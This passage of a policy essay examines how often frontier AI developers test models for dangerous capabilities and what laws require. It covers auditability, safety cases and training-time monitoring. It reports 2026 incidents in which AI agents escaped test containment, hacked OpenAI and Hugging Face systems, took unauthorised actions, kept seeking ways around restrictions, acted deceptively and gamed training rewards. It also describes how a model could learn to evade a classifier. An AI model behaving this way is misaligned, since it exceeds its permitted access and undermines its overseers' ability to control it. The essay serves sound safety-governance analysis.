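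The information also gets old between reports. If one report has a coverage date 30 days before publication and the next comes out six months later, readers will by then be relying on a seven-month-old description. At a growth rate of 30x a year, effective compute increases about 7x in that time. An extra analysis would fill the gap only if Anthropic judged a new model to be significantly more capable.

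Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The first had appeared in February, so the interval was close to the longest in Anthropic's range. In the new report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the systems meant to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. If the gap ran up to the summer, it was already open when the first report came out. A publication deadline makes a company review its safeguards regularly, but it can't ensure that the company finds their flaws.

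### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, no longer included the 6x and three-month figures. The company planned to test its most powerful models regularly and to set each alert level to give warning before a model reached a threshold. If progress sped up, it could also test more often or change the alert level. The April 2026 version keeps this option.

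This lets Google DeepMind adjust the interval and the alert level to suit each other. But an outsider who knows neither the interval nor the buffer can't tell whether they match.

OpenAI's 2025 framework replaced the 2x rule with the criteria described earlier, which depend on the kind of change and, for smaller updates, on whether the capability gain is unexpectedly large. OpenAI can detect such a gain only if it runs light tests on every update.

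### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI mostly set dates for reports and leave developers to decide when to test. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to setting a testing schedule. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. During the rest of the model's life, they run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures.

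Each company chooses its own trigger points, but it has to describe and justify them to the EU's AI Office. Signatories also send the Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, for example if the model has not changed or a more capable one will follow within a month.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must explain in their own frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial, and review those frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

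New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian law. It adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, but this applies only after something has gone wrong.

| Rule | When tests are due | When reports are due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | At 4x effective compute, or after six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation | After each full assessment, to the company's leaders |
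| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No fixed point | Every three to six months, plus analyses of significantly more capable models |
| EU Code of Practice | Before release, then at trigger points the company chooses | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Senate Bill 53 | As the company's own framework provides | At release, and every three months or on another schedule for internal use |

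A company can also cover its legal duties and its own policy in separate documents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for Senate Bill 53. He takes this as evidence that the company will, if necessary, submit one thing for the law and another "for real". Anthropic's policy openly provides for separate documents where the law differs from it, and the two need not conflict. But an outsider must read both to learn which tests Anthropic has promised and which of those promises a regulator can enforce.

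### What an auditor can check

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own policy. The reviewers look at procedures, "not substantive outcomes". They could easily confirm that a Risk Report came out within six months of the last one. But to find a breach of the "significantly more capable" rule, they would have to disagree with Anthropic about how capable a model is, which is a question of substance.

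Reviewers can verify a 4x rule more easily than a case-by-case judgement, as long as the developer fixes the test data, the baseline curve and the formula beforehand. They can then repeat the calculation and see whether the result is above 4. But that number is only weakly connected to danger, since an average can hide a much larger gain in one dangerous skill. A developer that wanted to avoid a check would also know exactly what number to stay below.

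The measure can stop working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored close to the maximum. If staff used such tests for the quick screen, a much better model would score about the same as the last one and not trigger a full assessment. Staff who work with the model every day would probably notice the difference.

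A fixed interval is the easiest rule to audit, but it doesn't adjust when progress speeds up, as METR found had happened at Anthropic. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that outsiders struggle to gauge the pace because most research happens inside the companies. Staff should therefore be the first to know when an interval has become too long, which is a good reason to let them shorten it, although they don't always notice in time.

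### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example of what judgement involves in practice. Among other conditions, AI capabilities must advance at double the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. The doubled rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automation caused much of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

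Anthropic rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a constant or slowing pace of progress does not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The first measurements were very close to the threshold of 2x. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below 2x. METR, which had read the unredacted version, calculated 1.97x from the report's own figures, according to Zinner. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's later estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.5x to 2.8x, so the measurements could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

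Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its prospectus changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress |

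A day before the last of these, Anthropic published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. This is compatible with the later statement, which is about the pace of research rather than a single model.

A fixed trigger based on test scores could not have produced the November decision. Zinner explains that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. The policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects, and Anthropic did so before it had a model it thought met the threshold, as supporters of case-by-case judgement would hope.

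But outsiders have very little to check it against. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It had also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's wider assessment. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The next Risk Report was not due until February 2027, so the public's main source meanwhile was a document written for investors.

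It is also unclear what the November decision requires. Anthropic must get a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers would need to judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. But the decision was about the pace of progress, and Anthropic did not think its newest model had crossed that threshold. So a company could accept that it had met the threshold and still argue that none of its models required the review.

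Anthropic has invited outside reviews anyway, and they have found weaknesses. METR concluded that the section on automated research in the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed that the risk was very low. METR's review of the same section in the August report did not come out until 5 November, 83 days after the report. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but even then they would be judging decisions the company had already acted on.

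### Who pays for a delay

Under both versions 2.2 and 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions. If they conclude that a model is significantly more capable, their staff have to write another analysis, and the findings may delay a product. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can limit the two officials' discretion somewhat by asking for an outside review of a Risk Report, but it would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

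Companies sometimes choose to wait. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. In the earlier 90-day example, the two-week stops at each check under a 2x rule also added up to six weeks.

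So a developer can choose to be more careful than its rules require. But Anthropic was also free to start in November, and a company under more pressure or less interested in safety would probably have done so.

Amodei (2026) does not want to rely on voluntary restraint either, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Mathur, regulators could also block a release, or even training, if they judged the risk unacceptable. thezvi supports the idea but doubts that anyone can write requirements for risk reports that a determined company could not game. He thinks the reports have been useful because companies have mostly kept to the spirit of the exercise.

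Amodei also proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. thezvi sees this as a partial answer, though he says that companies have not given evaluators everything they promised. An evaluator with enough access could object on the day staff decide that a model is not significantly more capable, while a reader of the next Risk Report might not learn of the decision until months later, if at all.

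Developers could make judgement easier to check without giving up its advantages. Version 2.2 already had the main part of the solution, because staff could bring a full assessment forward but could not put it off. A developer could restore such a limit on the time between assessments and shorten it when progress speeds up, publishing its reasons each time. It could also record the scores and the reasoning whenever staff decide a new model does not need a full assessment. If users later found the model could do far more than the scores suggested, a reviewer could use that record to check whether staff had good reason to skip the assessment.

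## What a check must come before: further training, internal use or release

Besides setting how often to test a model, a developer has to decide whether further training, use inside the company, or release to customers must wait for the results. This decision determines which harms the check can prevent.

### What each deadline protects

A check before release protects the public from customers who would misuse the model, because the company can still withhold it or add filters. In an essay on the risks of unreleased models, METR compares such testing to crash tests for cars. Crash tests come early enough because a car still in the factory endangers hardly anyone.

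An AI model can cause harm before it is released. A thief can copy the weights, or an employee can misuse abilities that nobody outside the company knows about. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for, even during training.

A check before internal use can prevent misuse by employees and harmful actions by the model in the company's daily work. Limiting theft or harmful actions during training requires a check before training continues, because the dangerous weights exist as soon as the model crosses the threshold. METR adds that training is harder to undo than the later steps. A company can withdraw a product or stop its staff from using a model, but the weights can still be stolen.

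In the 90-day run where the model crosses a capability threshold on day 40, training and routine tests last until day 100. Staff then start to use the model, and the company releases it on day 160. The table shows how many days the dangerous model has only the weaker safeguards, assuming that stronger ones are ready and that the developer turns them on as soon as a check detects the crossing.

| Check that detects the crossing | Exposed to theft | In training and routine tests | In internal use | In customers' hands |
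|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training continues, day 60 | 20 days | 20 days | None | None |
| Before internal use, day 100 | 60 days | 60 days | None | None |
| Before release, day 150 | 110 days | 60 days | 50 days | None |

All three checks protect customers equally well. But if the company checks the model only before release, a thief has 110 days to steal the dangerous model, which is also acting in the company's systems during that time.

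A check before release can keep a model from customers, as when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to push ahead without permission, according to reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning.

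Some models never reach a release check. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A policy that required tests only before release would never have applied to Anthropic's strongest known model.

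METR calls for, at minimum, a test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. OpenAI's rules have not always required this. They require safeguards for a "High" model only before deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, applies its risk assessments to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

### What went wrong in 2026

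In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported harmful actions by models that were in training, under test or in limited internal use.

| Incident | Stage | Unseen capability gain | Containment failure | What the developer paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, described on 20 July | Limited internal use | Yes | Yes | Internal access to the model |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | Testing | Unclear | Yes | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August |
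| Claude models, disclosed on 30 July and 4 August | Testing | No sign of one | Yes, in the three July cases | Outside hacking tests, and higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks |
| OpenAI's model in training, 20 September | Training | No sign of one | Yes | Training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days |

OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing tests, designed for models that worked for shorter periods, had missed this behavior. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

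OpenAI discovered the problem only through internal use, so a check before internal use would not have been enough here. Letting a few monitored staff use a model can therefore be part of the check, as long as the company limits access to them until it has studied the results.

The best-known incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* notes that these were research models with reduced safeguards and that OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data.

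Containment clearly failed. The agents' hacking ability also exceeded what the test environment could withstand, but this is weak evidence that they had gained ability unnoticed, because OpenAI had treated its strongest models as "High" in hacking since February. Astra, which OpenAI later rated "Critical", was not involved. OpenAI had run its own tests without the safeguards used on its public products at the time. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, judging by tests run afterwards, those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

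Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems because an outside tester's environment was wrongly connected to the internet. In a fourth, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions. The models in the first three cases didn't have to break out of anything, so those cases are little evidence of how well they can hack. Anthropic had missed the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In its later assessment, it acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe.

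Anthropic was also late to discover its incidents. The earliest took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

In OpenAI's September incident, a network configuration error gave a model limited internet access during training rather than testing. The halt that followed lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. A capability check the day before might have scored the model accurately without revealing this mistake in its environment.

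None of these incidents involved a model known to have crossed a capability threshold between two scheduled checks, so they are stronger evidence for better containment and monitoring than for more frequent capability checks. But they show that a model can cause harm before release, so a developer who discovered a crossing only at release would be too late to prevent this kind of harm.

The July incidents also show that the checks themselves can be dangerous. To elicit a model's full capabilities, testers remove its refusals and give it hard tasks that reward persistence. A hacking test can therefore be among the riskiest things a developer does with a model, so containment has to be in place before the check begins. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, to state in the prompt what the model may not touch, and to confirm that each task can be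 solved, because a model that cannot solve its task will often look for a way around it.

### Watching a model while it trains

Before the July incident, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. In an August statement, OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest public model at the time.

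Simple detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

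OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident with the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Under the 30-minute rule, staff would have stopped the agents about an hour after the escape. OpenAI designed the system with this incident in mind, so the replay was a fairly easy test. The September incident is better evidence because nobody had seen it before. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

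Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It had to modify the classifier for reinforcement learning, because a model penalised whenever the classifier caught it could learn to avoid being caught instead of learning to behave.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the computation being monitored. If generating the model's answers takes half the compute in a reinforcement learning run, monitoring would add about 10% to the run's compute. Two full checks at 1% each, as in the earlier example, would add 2%.

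### Why monitoring cannot replace a capability check

Continuous monitoring is better than periodic checks at finding rare harmful acts. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful act in one of every 10,000 tasks. A periodic check with 100 tasks has about a 1% chance of including an attempt. A training run of a million tasks would include about 100 attempts, and a monitor that catches 95% of them would miss about five.

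Two models that never attempt a cyberattack can each complete a million tasks without setting off an alert, even if one is far below the threshold for dangerous hacking and the other is just above it. A thief who stole the second model could fine-tune it to attack, and the monitoring records would have given no warning that it was able to. To learn how far a model is from a threshold, testers have to ask it to attempt dangerous tasks as well as it can in a safe environment and score the results.

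*Path to Astra* reports OpenAI's tests of capability and behaviour separately. OpenAI measured how well a model could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and whether it would attack nearby security systems when its assigned task was very hard. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the behaviour tests and Astra in none. But Astra was the better hacker and therefore more dangerous, so a developer that looked only at behaviour would have wrongly concluded that Astra needed less protection.

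Monitoring also requires that developers can follow what the model is doing. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on capability limits and demonstrate adequate safeguards before building models beyond them. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Periodic measurement would then determine when a developer must prove that continuous monitoring still works.

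To locate the limits, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss:

perplexity = e^L

A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. A loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of 10. Perplexity has the same weaknesses as the loss when used to measure danger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.

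### Safety cases for training runs

In September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run goes ahead, whether or not the model is near a threshold. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those used in aviation and nuclear power.

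The guidelines cover alignment training (teaching a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. Developers would clean up training tasks that reward cheating and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. They would also measure how often a model recognises a test and set a level at which the run may not proceed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI wants developers, after a safety analysis, to use snapshots from frontier runs to search for weaknesses in the test environments. A snapshot can thus help staff find out whether containment will hold for the next stretch of training, which a capability score shows only indirectly.

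Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The people in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which would give them a reason to take it seriously, but they would still be judging a run that their company wants to finish.

By November, OpenAI had a technical means of enforcing part of this. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that authorises research jobs. Every job that involves agents must have an approved safety case, and the model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of someone ordering it to stop. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests, so research stops during an outage rather than continuing without oversight.

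The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A model could still become dangerous in pre-training, or staff could start using it, without such a case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a wider process in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet be sure how the model will behave.

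Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases are a reliable way to pace AI development. He objects to schemes that block only dangerous deployments, comparing them to a driver who waits until the edge of a cliff to brake. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this objection because they apply during training. His other objection is harder to answer. He argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers under pressure to continue will fall back on unprincipled judgements. A safety case that relies on a capability estimate also inherits the estimate's errors. If weak elicitation puts a model 4x below a threshold it has already crossed, even a carefully structured safety case will be wrong.

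### What earlier checks cost

An early check can reduce how much training a developer has to discard. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Anthropic went back to a snapshot from before the behaviour appeared and lost three days of reinforcement learning. If it had noticed only at the end of a long run, it would have had to choose between discarding weeks of work and trying to remove the behaviour through more training.

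A high score on an early snapshot is a good reason to act at once, but a low score is weak evidence about the finished model. A developer that tests on day 60 and finds nothing therefore still has to test again before internal use. Early tests are also riskier to run because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, models in development may not have finished their safety training.

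Stopping unsafe tests also creates a safety risk. While Anthropic's outside hacking evaluations were on hold, the company had less independent evidence about its unreleased models. If other training continued in those weeks, the models could have become more capable without anyone outside the company measuring the change. A developer that pauses its tests should also pause the training most likely to raise the abilities those tests measure.

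OpenAI says that its new requirements slow the pace of releases and that its security work after July caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It cites the competitive disadvantage from the September pause as a reason for common standards, so that a careful company doesn't fall behind a careless one. This argument serves OpenAI's interests, but the problem exists whatever its motives, because a check that holds up training burdens the developer much more than one that runs alongside work on the next product.

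*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) proposes that developers publish how long they take to build a model and how long they take to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every 50 days, but its specialists need 60 days to check each one and can check only one at a time. The first check starts immediately, but each later model waits ten days longer than the one before. The seventh waits 60 days for its check to start, and by then the company has finished the eighth.
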